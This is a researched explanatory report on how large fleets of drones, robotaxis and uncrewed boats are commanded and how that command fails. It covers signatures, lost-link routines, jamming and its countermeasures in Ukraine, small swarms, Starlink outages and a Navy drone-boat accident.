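# Secure command and control of large fleets of autonomous devices

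## How a large fleet is commanded, and how command fails

Command and control is the military term for the arrangements for directing forces: who may give an order, how the order reaches the unit that must carry it out, and how word of the result comes back. Uncrewed machines need the same arrangements. Armies now buy millions of drones, and companies run thousands of robotaxis. Their staff could not steer that many by hand, so the machines hold a course, avoid obstacles and sometimes choose their next task on their own.

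A fleet is all the devices that answer to one organisation's command system, whether or not they cooperate. The narrower term swarm means a group of devices that coordinate among themselves on a shared task. The operator is the person who gives a device or group its orders and is answerable for them. Command is secure when the operator keeps human authority even if a link drops, a program has a fault or an attacker gets in. Human authority means being able, in practice, to set the task and its limits, see what is happening, and change or stop it. Most of the difficulty is in achieving this in practice. For example, a stop button that works on one test drone is weak evidence that the operator could stop ten thousand drones when a third of them are out of radio range.

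### The path of an order

Suppose an operator wants a drone to search a stretch of coast and be back by dusk. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes unmanned aircraft as flying on preprogrammed routes and on commands from a ground station. The operator enters the order on a screen at the station, which checks the operator's identity and whether that person may command this drone. The station then packs the order into a message with the drone's number, a running count or time stamp, and a cryptographic mark. It sends the message over the command link, the radio, cable or satellite path that carries orders to a device and returns its reports.

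When an order arrives, the onboard computer checks the mark, discards anything stale or meant for another drone, and compares the order with limits the owner set earlier, such as a boundary the drone may not cross. If the order passes these checks, the flight software breaks "search this coast" into headings, heights and motor speeds, which it recalculates many times a second with no human involved. The drone reports its position, battery level and progress as it flies.

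Fern, Rorie and Shively's *UAS Contingency Management*, a simulation study of drones in civil airspace, describes the link as two streams, with commands going up and telemetry (the machine's readings about itself) coming down. If no report arrives, the operator cannot tell whether the drone never received an order, rejected it, or carried it out just before its transmitter failed.

When a drone can no longer receive its operator's signals, it follows a preprogrammed routine called its lost-link behaviour. Most drones return to base, according to Fern and colleagues, but the routines vary a good deal between aircraft and missions. The digital-rights group EFF has put online a written procedure for the Shadow, a US military drone. Under that procedure, the aircraft holds at a fixed point until communications return, and lands at a recovery site if they don't.

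A maker or owner can also reach the devices through a management channel, to update, configure or disable many of them at once. This channel may run through the same antenna as the command link. An order sent over the command link changes what one device or group does next, while an update sent over the management channel can change how every device in the fleet handles every later order. Different people often control the two. The operator has the command link, but the management channel may belong to a maker's engineers in another country, who can switch off the fleet even while the operator has perfect radio contact with it.

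### Keys and signatures

Both paths depend on keys. A key is a long number that a computer uses to scramble messages or to mark them. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and authentication shows where it came from and that nobody has altered it. In the simplest scheme, the station and the drone share one secret key for both jobs. If a careless owner gives a million drones the same key, whoever recovers one crashed drone may hold the key to the rest. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage to one machine, but the owner then has a million keys to guard.

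Digital signatures remove part of that burden. The owner keeps a private key and uses it to sign commands and software updates. Each device carries only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one, so someone who captures a drone does not get a key that could sign orders to the others.

A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the order, but not that the order was sensible or that this person had any right to the key. An attacker can also record a signed order and transmit it again with its signature still valid, which is why orders carry a count or time stamp. Withdrawing a stolen key is difficult because a drone that has been out of contact for a week has not received the notice and still accepts the key. Keys that expire by themselves solve this problem, but a drone that stays out of contact too long will then reject its real owner, so the owner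 has to decide which mistake is less harmful.

### Who relays and who decides

In the simplest layout, every device exchanges messages with one hub, and if the hub fails, the operator loses contact with the fleet. In a mesh network, the devices relay one another's messages, so an order can travel around a hill or a failed transmitter. Each relay adds delay and uses radio capacity, and if the devices become too sparse, the mesh may split into disconnected groups. A faulty or hostile relay can still delay or drop a signed order, but if it changes the order, the signature will fail the next check.

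A mesh determines how messages travel but not where decisions are made, and people often confuse the two. Under central control, one computer plans for every device. It has the best overview, but the whole fleet depends on it and on the links to it. Under decentralised control, each group of devices has a local controller that works out the details of a task assigned from above, so the fleet loses only one group if a controller fails. Under fully distributed control, there is no leader, and each device acts on common rules and on messages from its neighbours. Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology claim a fully distributed design in NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator*, in which one soldier starts the drones and they divide up the work by "autonomous negotiation".

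A swarm under distributed control can lose almost any member and keep working, which makes it attractive to armies. It is also harder to stop, because it has no leader to switch off and a stop order has to reach every drone, including those that have lost contact. One remedy is to give each drone permission to operate that expires after a set time unless a new signed order renews it. If that time is too short, a brief radio failure ends the mission, but if it is too long, the operator can't stop drones that are out of contact until their permission finally expires.

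### Four ways to lose command

The link can fail because of distance, a hill, a satellite outage or jamming, in which an enemy transmits radio noise so that the receiver cannot use the signal. The screen at the control station then freezes or goes blank. Cryptography does not help, because signing an order does not make it arrive. Spare communication paths help, and so does planning in advance how devices should behave when they lose the link.

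When an attacker deceives a drone, the operator's screen shows nothing wrong. Spoofing means sending a false signal or message that the receiver takes for a true one. Satellite navigation is an obvious target because most civil navigation signals carry no digital signature. A drone that has been given a false position will carry out a genuine order from its operator in the wrong place. The usual defence is to compare sources that one attacker would struggle to falsify together, such as the satellite position, the motion sensors and the camera view.

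An intruder who can give orders can use the machines, still in full working order, for the benefit of someone other than their owner. He may have a stolen password or key, or a way into the management channel. His orders pass signature checks because the signatures are real. The remaining defense is to limit how much any one key can do, for example by requiring a second person to approve fleet-wide orders and by building limits into each machine that no remote order can lift.

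Command can also fail because people cannot keep up, even when every link and program works. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at a given standard of performance, and swarm experiments and robotaxi companies have begun to measure it. Beyond that number, the operator approves whatever the software proposes, and human authority becomes mainly nominal.

These failures can feed one another. Jamming that cuts off five hundred drones also puts five hundred alerts in front of somebody.

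### The Fire Scout, August 2010

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that Northrop Grumman built for the US Navy. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal (2010). The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

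The unmanned helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital and out of contact for about 20 minutes, according to a Navy spokesman cited in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives the time as roughly 30 minutes and adds that the Defense Department had considered sending fighters to shoot the helicopter down. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby field.

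Accounts differ on what the software flaw caused. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) blamed it for the loss of contact. The Navy, in FlightGlobal, said only that a software anomaly let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedures. On that reading, the loss of contact was ordinary, and the software failed in responding to it. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on the trade magazine Aviation Week, gives a likely mechanism. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the software abandoned the routine, so the helicopter was following neither its operators nor its fallback.

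Years earlier, Space War's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* had reported a successful trial of the routine. But a trial that cuts the link cleanly will not reveal a fault that occurs only when a command arrives at the moment of changeover. The Navy restricted how the aircraft could fly and wrote a software correction. One repair for faults of this sort is to keep the device in its fallback, once begun, until the link has held steady for some seconds and the operator has deliberately taken back control.

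Two things limited the harm. The helicopter's transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft to air-traffic control, broadcast the code for lost communications, and the Navy had a second control station available. In a worse case, a US Army Shadow drone lost its link shortly after takeoff, failed to turn back, and flew for more than five hours across Arizona, New Mexico and Colorado, according to FLYING Magazine. A camper found it ten days later in a tree, 632 miles from where it started.

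When a drone does follow its lost-link routine as written, air traffic controllers seem to cope. Fern and colleagues had twelve retired controllers handle a busy simulated sector of Southern California while a single drone lost its link and either turned for home after one minute, turned for home after eight, or held its course. Neither safety nor the controllers' workload differed significantly from runs in which nothing went wrong. This is reassuring for a single drone that follows its program, but the study did not test many drones losing their links at once.

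In 2011, a year after the Washington flight, the Navy's Rear Admiral William Shannon objected in Breaking Defense to a Pentagon tester's decision to mark Fire Scout missions as incomplete because of lost links. He argued that five minutes without data in a five-hour mission should not count as failure. He has a point for a single helicopter with a sound fallback. But five minutes in five hours is 1.7% of the time, and if 100,000 drones in the air had links of that quality, about 1,700 would be out of contact and flying on their lost-link behaviour at any given moment.

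### How large the fleets really are

Drone figures in the millions are real, but they count manufacture. Volodymyr Zelenskyy said on 15 July 2026 that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and would reach 20 million (President of Ukraine, *The President*, 2026). Other official figures are lower because they measure different things. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million a year for FPV drones alone, the small type that a pilot steers through its camera. The defence minister put deliveries of FPV drones to the forces at 3 million in 2025 (ArmyInform, *By the end of this year, the Armed Forces of Ukraine will*, 2025).

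Those drones go out to many units and do not fly together. Most have one pilot each, and the enemy destroys them or they destroy themselves. Even the heaviest daily use is in the thousands. *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours* (Katola, 2026) mentions one October day above 10,000.

Entertainment shows fly the most drones at one time. Guinness World Records' *Most remote controlled multirotors/drones airborne simultaneously* (2026) lists 33,615 over Dujiangyan, in China's Sichuan province, on 20 May 2026. BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed* (2026) gives a separate record of 22,580 for drones flown from a single computer. Show drones follow paths that designers planned beforehand, and nobody is trying to stop them. In Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026), CETC, a Chinese state-owned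 maker of military swarms, warned against judging by spectacle.

Fleets controlled by a single operator are smaller still. Chinese state television claimed that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones in a test, NDTV reported, but nobody outside China appears to have verified this. In combat, a Ukrainian officer's unit usually sends three drones together and has sent as many as eight, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

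| What the number counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drones Ukraine produces in a year | 10 million | President of Ukraine, July 2026 |
| Drones aloft in one choreographed show | 33,615 | Guinness World Records, May 2026 |
| Drones under one operator, in a test | More than 200 (claimed) | NDTV, from Chinese state television |
| Drones under one operator, in combat | Usually 3, at most 8 | Straight Arrow News, from one Ukrainian unit |

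No public source appears to show anything close to millions of drones under one command. Even Replicator, the Pentagon's programme for attritable drones (cheap enough that the owner accepts losing them), aimed at thousands. But phone makers routinely update millions of devices through one management channel.

### Why identical copies matter

The Navy had six Fire Scouts under test in 2010, and it restricted the whole type, presumably because the other five carried the same software. A flaw in every copy could cause the loss of at most six aircraft, but in a fleet of 1,000,000 devices it could cause the loss of all 1,000,000.

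Suppose first that devices fail independently, from causes such as a worn motor or a bad battery, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any given day. The fleet loses about 10 devices a day. It will lose 6 on some days and 15 on others, but it should lose more than 30 less than once in ten million days. The owner can order spares to match.

If a single flaw shared by every device has the same daily chance of disabling them all, the average loss is still 10 devices a day, since 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10. But on almost every day no devices fail, and on one day they all do. The chance that this day falls within the next 100 is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100, or about 0.1%. Engineers call the failure of many devices at the same time from one cause a common-mode failure.

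A fleet's operating record is a poor guide to the risk that a shared flaw will bring down every device at once. With a million devices, the owner observes a million trials a day of a fault that strikes each device independently, enough to estimate its rate within weeks. The owner observes only one trial a day of a shared flaw, because all the copies fail together or not at all. To be 95% confident from a clean record alone that the daily chance of a collapse is below 1 in 100,000, the owner would have to watch the fleet run without one for about 300,000 days, or 820 years.

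The constant daily chance is a simplification, and probably an optimistic one. Shared flaws tend to stay dormant until something triggers them, such as a bad update or an unusual date, and an attacker who knows of one can exploit it on the day the fleet is needed most.

Splitting the million devices into ten different designs of 100,000, each with its own unrelated flaw, raises the chance of losing at least one design within 100 days to about 1%, but makes the chance of losing all ten on one day negligible. Ukraine already has some of this protection, because more than 160 companies make FPV drones there, according to its National Security and Defense Council. The protection is weaker where those companies buy the same radio or copy the same code. But a fleet of many designs is harder to train for, repair and command.

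An owner whose devices are all identical can still update them in stages. In a fleet of a million, sending an update to 1,000 devices and waiting a day before updating the rest exposes only those 1,000 if the update is bad. But if the update fixes a flaw that an attacker already knows about, the wait leaves the other 999,000 vulnerable for another day.

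## Ukraine: commanding drones while the radio link is under attack

Signatures and staged updates do not help a drone that cannot receive its operator's signal. Both armies in Ukraine jam the frequencies that the other side's drones use, so drone crews near the front face this problem every day. They keep launching drones because little else does as much damage. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, credited drones with destroying nearly 85% of enemy targets at the front and causing 70–80% of Russian casualties. Neither figure shows how many drones Ukraine lost.

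### Why the nearer transmitter wins

A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so in free space, with no ground or hills in the way, its power falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its operator and 1 km from an enemy jammer, and both transmit with equal power through the same kind of antenna. The jammer is 10 times closer, so the drone receives its signal 10² = 100 times more strongly. This gives the jammer a 20 decibel (dB) advantage, since every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

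To match the jammer, the operator would have to transmit with 100 times the power, which takes a much bigger transmitter and makes the operator easier to find. An attacking drone also flies away from its operator and towards whatever the jammer protects, so its link becomes easier to jam as it approaches. Real ground usually adds to the operator's disadvantage, because a signal that travels a long way close to the ground fades faster than the square law predicts.

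Spread spectrum can make up the difference. The transmitter spreads each message over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs, using a pattern the receiver also knows. The receiver uses the pattern to squeeze the message back into its original band. The jammer's noise does not follow the pattern, so it stays spread out and the receiver filters out most of it. The gain is the width of the whole band divided by the width the message needs. A stream of commands that needs 10 kHz and is spread over 10 MHz gains a factor of 1,000, or 30 dB. The operator was 20 dB behind and is now 10 dB ahead, so the receiver ends up with ten times as much signal as jamming.

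Cheap radios often lack this gain. Makers designed many of them for hobbyists, who must stay within narrow civilian bands and have no enemy studying the pattern. A secret pattern also requires accurate timing and a key in every drone, which adds cost to a machine that may fly only once.

Video is harder to protect than commands. If a picture needs 5 MHz, spreading it a thousandfold would take 5,000 MHz, far more than a small drone's radio can cover. Video travels from the drone to the operator, and a jammer beside the target is about as far from the operator's receiver as the drone is, so the jammer has no advantage of distance. But it may well have more power than the drone's small, battery-powered transmitter. The operator can therefore lose the video while the drone still receives every command.

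### Changing frequency

A crew without a spread-spectrum radio can still move to a frequency that the enemy is not jamming. This makes the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, hard to jam. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian company unveils new mid-range drone designed to exhaust Russian air defenses*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, said that Ukraine does not know which frequency the Molniya uses and that it could be anything from 150 to 2,800 MHz.

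A jammer that covers that whole range at once has to spread its power over 2,650 MHz. If the drone listens on a channel 10 MHz wide, only 1/265 of the jamming power falls within it, a loss of about 24 dB. That more than cancels the 20 dB the jammer gained by being close. The Kyiv Independent noted that supplying the extra power uses more of the defenders' fuel and wears out their generators.

The protection lasts only while the frequency in use stays secret. Beskrestnov suggested detecting the controller's signal and jamming that frequency, and a jammer that can do this regains the 24 dB. The Molniya is also hard to locate because, according to Beskrestnov, it receives commands but transmits nothing. This is a serious drawback for the operator, who can redirect it or call it off but gets no picture and no confirmation that the order arrived.

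### Relays and mesh networks

A relay drone reduces the jammer's advantage by repeating the operator's signal from closer to the attacking drone. If the attacking drone is 2 km from the relay and 1 km from the jammer, the jammer's signal is only 2² = 4 times stronger (6 dB), instead of 100 times without the relay. According to iPress.ua, Ukrainian crews have used eight-rotor drones as relays, and in one case connected several FPV drones to a larger drone that served as an airborne radio hub. This let the pilots sit further back.

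The operator can see the picture and change or cancel the order only while the relay works. A relay has to transmit constantly, so the enemy can locate it, and shooting down a single hub cuts off every drone that connects through it. A mesh network spreads that risk over many drones. iPress.ua also describes drones that switch to a neighbour's radio when a mobile-phone connection fails. According to an industry description, the switch takes milliseconds if the system is well designed. A US Navy task force reported good results from a mesh of drones and uncrewed boats in a 2022 exercise, and the British Army has tried a mesh with a single operator and plans for 50 drones in one network, but conditions for radios are much easier in an exercise than on the Ukrainian front.

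Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because mesh networks are hard to scale up, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from The Economist. Traffic grows quickly in the simplest kind of mesh, where every drone repeats every message once. If each drone sends one status message, 3 drones make about 9 transmissions, 25 make 625, and 100 make 10,000. Better designs repeat messages less, but this leaves each message fewer routes around a jammed or destroyed drone.

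Crews can also use software to choose routes on which the radio link should hold. Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian company, sells software that models enemy jamming and radio dead zones on a 3D map of the terrain, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*.

### Mobile-phone networks

A drone may be hundreds of kilometres from its operator but only a kilometre or two from a phone mast, so the operator's orders travel most of the distance by cable and only the last part by radio. TurDef's *Russia Deploys LTE-Controlled FPV Drones in Ukraine* points out that jamming the network in a city is politically and technically difficult for the defender, because civilians and soldiers both depend on it.

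Enea, which sells security systems to phone operators, reviewed about 30 types of drone from the war in a 2026 white paper, *Riders on the Cellular Storm*. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* summarises the paper's history of drones using phone networks. Long-range Russian drones that Ukraine recovered in late 2023 carried 4G modems with local SIM cards. At first they sent back only their positions, which told the Russians where each drone had come down. By early 2024 some were sending video, and later that year some small Russian drones also received commands over the phone network. One carried three modems, presumably so that it could keep flying if it lost a connection.

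Ukraine used the same idea on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian air bases. Trucks carried 117 small drones close to the bases, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. iPress.ua reports that pilots in Ukraine then controlled the drones through Russia's own phone network, while autopilot software handled basic navigation. The pilots received video and position reports and could steer.

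The drawback of this method is that the enemy's phone companies carry every order. After the attack, Russian authorities shut down mobile service more often in the affected regions, which also cut off residents. A narrower response is to look for phones that behave unusually. The military analyst Jack Watling said in UNITED24 Media that a mobile phone travelling at 350 km/h is suspicious. He added that a phone company could block its SIM card, but only if the company works closely with the security services. Enea also prefers blocking individual users to shutting down regions. Its argument is reasonable, though the company would profit if governments agreed.

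Enea's Cathal McDaid expects that only a minority of drones will ever use phone networks, mostly for missions deep behind enemy lines. Satellite links such as Starlink work in places without phone masts, but Help Net Security notes that these links add weight and depend on someone granting access.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light instead of by radio, so radio jamming does not affect them. The fibre carries enough data to give the operator a clear picture until impact. If a person walks into view two seconds before the strike, the operator can still turn the drone away. None of the radio methods gives the operator as much control near a jammer.

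The drone can go no further than its cable, and the spool adds weight that could otherwise go to battery or cargo. The fibre can also snag on a tree or snap, so the drone needs sensible lost-link behaviour like any other. For a large fleet, the worse problem is labour. Usually one pilot watches the video from one drone, so twenty drones need twenty pilots.

### Onboard guidance for the last stretch

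Onboard guidance is designed for a radio link that will probably fail near the target. The operator flies the drone until the target appears in the camera and marks it on the screen. Software then looks for the same shape in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, even if no further commands arrive. The American company Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of kits that can lock on to a target, according to The Straits Times. The number delivered does not show how often the lock holds.

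The Gaze notes that the computer makes each drone more expensive. Once the link is lost, the operator cannot see whether the software is still following the right vehicle or has switched to a similar one beside it, and cannot call the drone off.

How much this matters depends on how long the drone flies alone, which we can estimate roughly from the earlier calculation. Suppose the jammer is next to the target, 11 km from the operator, and the drone flies straight toward the target at 100 km/h. Suppose also that its command radio works as long as the operator's signal, after any spread-spectrum gain, is at least ten times as strong as the jamming.

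| Command radio and jammer | Distance from target when the link fails | Time the drone flies alone |
|---|---|---|
| No spread-spectrum gain, jammer of equal power | 8.4 km | 5 minutes |
| 30 dB gain, jammer of equal power | 1 km | 36 seconds |
| 30 dB gain, relay hovering 3 km from the target | 270 m | 10 seconds |
| 30 dB gain, no relay, jammer 100 times as powerful | 5.5 km | 3 minutes 18 seconds |

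A drone that flies alone for ten seconds after a person has just marked its target is not very different from an artillery shell in flight. In five minutes, however, a truck can drive off and an ambulance can park where it stood. At 8.4 km the operator probably could not have marked a target, so the drone would have to find one by itself. The same jamming can therefore leave the operator with nearly full authority or almost none, depending on the quality of the radio.

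### The small swarms in use

Several Ukrainian companies have combined these methods so that one operator can direct a handful of drones. Sine Engineering, in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika ("apiary") that handles communications, navigation and route planning for FPV drones. According to The Straits Times, the drones find their own way to an area the operator has chosen and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets he has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud said that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that moved too fast for drones sent one at a time. As a user, he is a more independent source than the maker, but he gave no numbers.

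Circling is a fairly safe way to wait, because a drone that never receives the order to strike has not been given a target. Its lost-link behaviour determines what it does when its battery runs low. Sine's popularity brings a different risk, because a flaw in one of its modules could turn up in drones from many manufacturers. *Ukraine's Sine Engineering launches joint defense tech initiative with Finland* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that the company supplies about 200 Ukrainian drone makers.

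The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar system for carrying cargo, without naming its maker. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click, and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, which seems too strong, because it also explains that they navigate "thanks to secure communications". If they need a radio signal to find their position, a strong enough jammer can presumably still disrupt their navigation. The ministry also says that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it does not give the number or say whether the battalion had more drones or better weather that month.

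Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, has the best-documented swarm. Its typical deployment is one scout and two bombers, according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The crew is an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets a search zone, marks targets on the scout's video and orders the strike. The drones then choose which bomber goes first, based on distance, remaining battery and bombs on board. They keep attacking until their software detects that the target has been destroyed.

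The operator can call off a mission, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit meant to make enemy interference harder. This considerably weakens the power to cancel. If the operator sees someone unexpected walk into the target area just after a transmission, he cannot send the order to stop for nearly a minute, and a bomber flying at 50 km/h covers about 830 m in that time. If jamming blocks the order, he has to wait another minute.

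Swarmer has tested up to 25 drones together, was preparing a test of 100, and designed its software to manage as many as 690. The work of preparing drones, such as charging batteries and attaching bombs, seems to keep the numbers in combat low, rather than the software. The company's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 drones or more, but that the number was lower in practice because each drone needs a team to prepare it. He told Defense One (2025) that the software cut the number of operators on a mission from nine to three.

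Almost all the numbers about these systems come from people who sell or sponsor them, and the numbers measure use rather than success. Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations in September 2025, and Euromaidan Press gave 82,000 combat missions a month later. The Cipher Brief, relaying the Wall Street Journal, mentions more than 100 uses, all with small groups of drones. That count and the 82,000 can both be right if most of the 82,000 missions used Swarmer's software without a swarm. Judging whether swarms work would require knowing what share of launched drones reached their targets, compared with the share for ordinary pilots facing the same jamming. Neither Swarmer's figures nor the ministry's allow that comparison.

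People also disagree on whether these groups of drones count as swarms. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, tell NATO that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. Alex Fink is Swarmer's chief executive in the United States. But Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* that swarms were "currently in the testing phase". *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from RUSI, a British defence institute that does not sell swarms, says that Ukraine has not used them on any meaningful scale. It instead describes a single operator with multiple platforms, which fits Pasika and the cargo drones well. Swarmer's bombers coordinate among themselves, so they meet the definition of a swarm, though a very small one.

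### Does jamming force autonomy?

Many people in the drone industry expect jamming to push armies towards drones that need no operator, because a drone that can't decide anything without its radio link is wasted once the link is jammed. To reach their targets, drones would have to make their own decisions, eventually including what to attack.

The trouble is that "decide" can mean different things. A drone makes a decision of a sort when it flies to a map reference without GPS or follows a truck that a person has marked, and jamming is a good reason to automate both tasks. But neither requires the drone to choose whom to attack, and most of the demand for autonomy is not for that. Sine's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, told Euromaidan Press that 70 to 80% of the present need is in reconnaissance, where a drone flies to an observation point, watches for about half an hour and returns while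 the pilot only turns the camera. Fink, whose company would benefit from bolder claims, told The Standard that the technology was not ready to be trusted to decide what is a valid target.

Fibre-optic control is a counterexample to the first step, because it keeps the operator connected through any amount of radio jamming. It isn't a general solution, because its range is limited and it needs too many people. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times, and Ukraine is short of trained pilots. So much of the pressure attributed to jamming comes from a shortage of people. That shortage is a reason to give each operator more drones, which Pasika and Swarmer do while leaving the choice of target to a person. Three drones are too few to show how far this fan-out can be increased.

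Where neither cable nor phone masts reach, an operator can still set limits before launch. The operator might order the drone to attack only armoured vehicles, only inside a box 2 km long and 1 km wide and within the next 20 minutes, and otherwise to return. The operator then keeps the part of human authority that consists of setting the task and its limits, but can no longer see what happens or stop it. The limits also depend on the drone's ability to apply them. A drone with a false position will put the box in the wrong place, and recognition software can mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

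Such orders work best where little can change between launch and strike, as with bombers parked on a military airfield. In a village that people are still leaving, much can change in 20 minutes, and a sensible time limit may be so short that the drone rarely finds a target. Whether an order of this kind meets the legal standards for human judgment is a separate question.

Evidence from the war so far is mixed on whether armies will keep live links to their drones or rely on onboard guidance. McDaid observed in Help Net Security that phone-connected drones gained functions during the war, so both sides evidently valued a live link even as onboard guidance improved. The same article mentions reports from late 2025 of drones without phone modems, which suggests that they relied on onboard guidance. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies judged in an April 2026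 report, cited by The Standard, that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

Russia's V2U attack drone suggests how drones can coordinate without radio. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in the queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. A jammer cannot interrupt this, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn and lead those behind it to do the same, and an operator without a link could not correct the order.

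Jamming is the strongest argument for letting software pick targets when the targets are moving far behind the front, where there is no phone coverage, the cable is too short and nobody can say before launch where the target will be. An army must then either let software pick the target or accept that many of its drones will come back or crash without finding anything. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law builds autonomy for drones, argued for the software option in The Standard by raising the prospect of Russia getting full autonomy first. That may persuade a general, but it is an argument about rivalry and would apply equally without jamming.

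## Starlink: many vehicles that depend on one network

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, can carry orders to vehicles that are out of range of both a direct radio link and a phone mast. A terminal, a flat dish small enough for a boat or a drone, exchanges signals with satellites overhead, and ground stations connect the satellites to the internet. The network had roughly 8,000 satellites in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025). Losing one satellite hardly matters because terminals constantly switch between them, but all the satellites are directed by the same software on the ground.

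### The outage of 24 July 2025

Starlink terminals around the world lost their connection shortly after 19:13 UTC on 24 July 2025. Service began to return at 21:31 and was back to normal by about 21:44, according to *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet traffic. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, blamed the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" in a statement that FedScoop's *Starlink outage impacted Starshield, its defense communications service* reproduces. SpaceX told its resellers that the outage began with a software upgrade to computers on the ground, according to an industry report that ThousandEyes cites. Mezha's *The cause of the global Starlink outage was technical work* adds that the upgrade overloaded those computers and essential services then failed.

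Outside measurements support SpaceX's explanation. A Starlink satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes, so faulty satellites would have caused problems that moved from region to region and recurred with each orbit. ThousandEyes instead saw every region fail at once. Some terminals could not find a satellite, while others reached a ground station but their traffic got no further. The satellites were probably working throughout, and this pattern suggests a fault in the control plane, the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and chooses routes for their traffic.

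The outage began just after 10 pm in Ukraine. Kyiv had received more than 50,000 terminals by that April, according to Polskie Radio, and the army relied on them along the entire front, the Kyiv Independent reported. Protz (2025), in *Starlink back online overnight*, confirms that the outage reached combat zones. Kohanets, in *Global Starlink Failure Temporarily Shuts Down Ukraine's Military Comms*, reports that it disrupted critical military communications, including systems that support drone operations. Many short-range drones take orders by direct radio, so their pilots could presumably still steer them while commanders further back could no longer see what was happening.

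The outage also took down Starshield, which SpaceX sells separately for military use. The US Space Force told FedScoop that its Starshield service runs over the Starlink satellites and network. An army using Starshield as a backup for Starlink would have lost both.

### Drone boats off California

Another global Starlink outage, in August 2025, cut the US Navy off from two dozen uncrewed boats during a test off California. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation of internal Navy documents published by Marine Link, reports that the boats were left "bobbing" and the test stopped for almost an hour. This was probably the outage of 18 August, which led to more than 30,000 complaints in the United States, according to it-daily. Reuters does not explain whether the boats stopped because their software made them or because they had no further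 orders.

A boat adrift for an hour in a one-knot current moves just under 2 km. That does little harm on a test range, but near rocks, a shipping lane or an enemy patrol, it could be enough to lose the boat.

The Navy had already had trouble with Starlink in April, without any outage. It was testing boats and flying drones together, and the vehicles needed more data than the connection could reliably carry. A safety report that Marine Link quotes concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also found problems with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

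A test with one boat would not reveal this problem. Suppose 24 boats each send video at 2 megabits per second, or 48 megabits per second in total. If each boat also sends a 500-byte position report every ten seconds, the reports together need less than 0.01 megabits per second. A sensible system therefore drops video first when the link is overloaded, so that orders and position reports still get through.

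Two accidents that summer had other causes. On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of harbour with the drone boat's self-driving mode off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the safety lock on that mode, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The software then tried to keep the drone boat 80 metres from every other object, although it was still tied to the support boat. The drone boat swerved, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. Other crews rescued him.

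In its preliminary finding, reported in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy also blames an "inadvertent command". The command link worked and a real operator sent the order, so it would have passed a signature check. The captain, who was in the most danger, had no way to take over the drone. The boats later got a physical button that blocks such commands and a prominent display of their current mode. This was a good fix because the button works whatever happens to the network.

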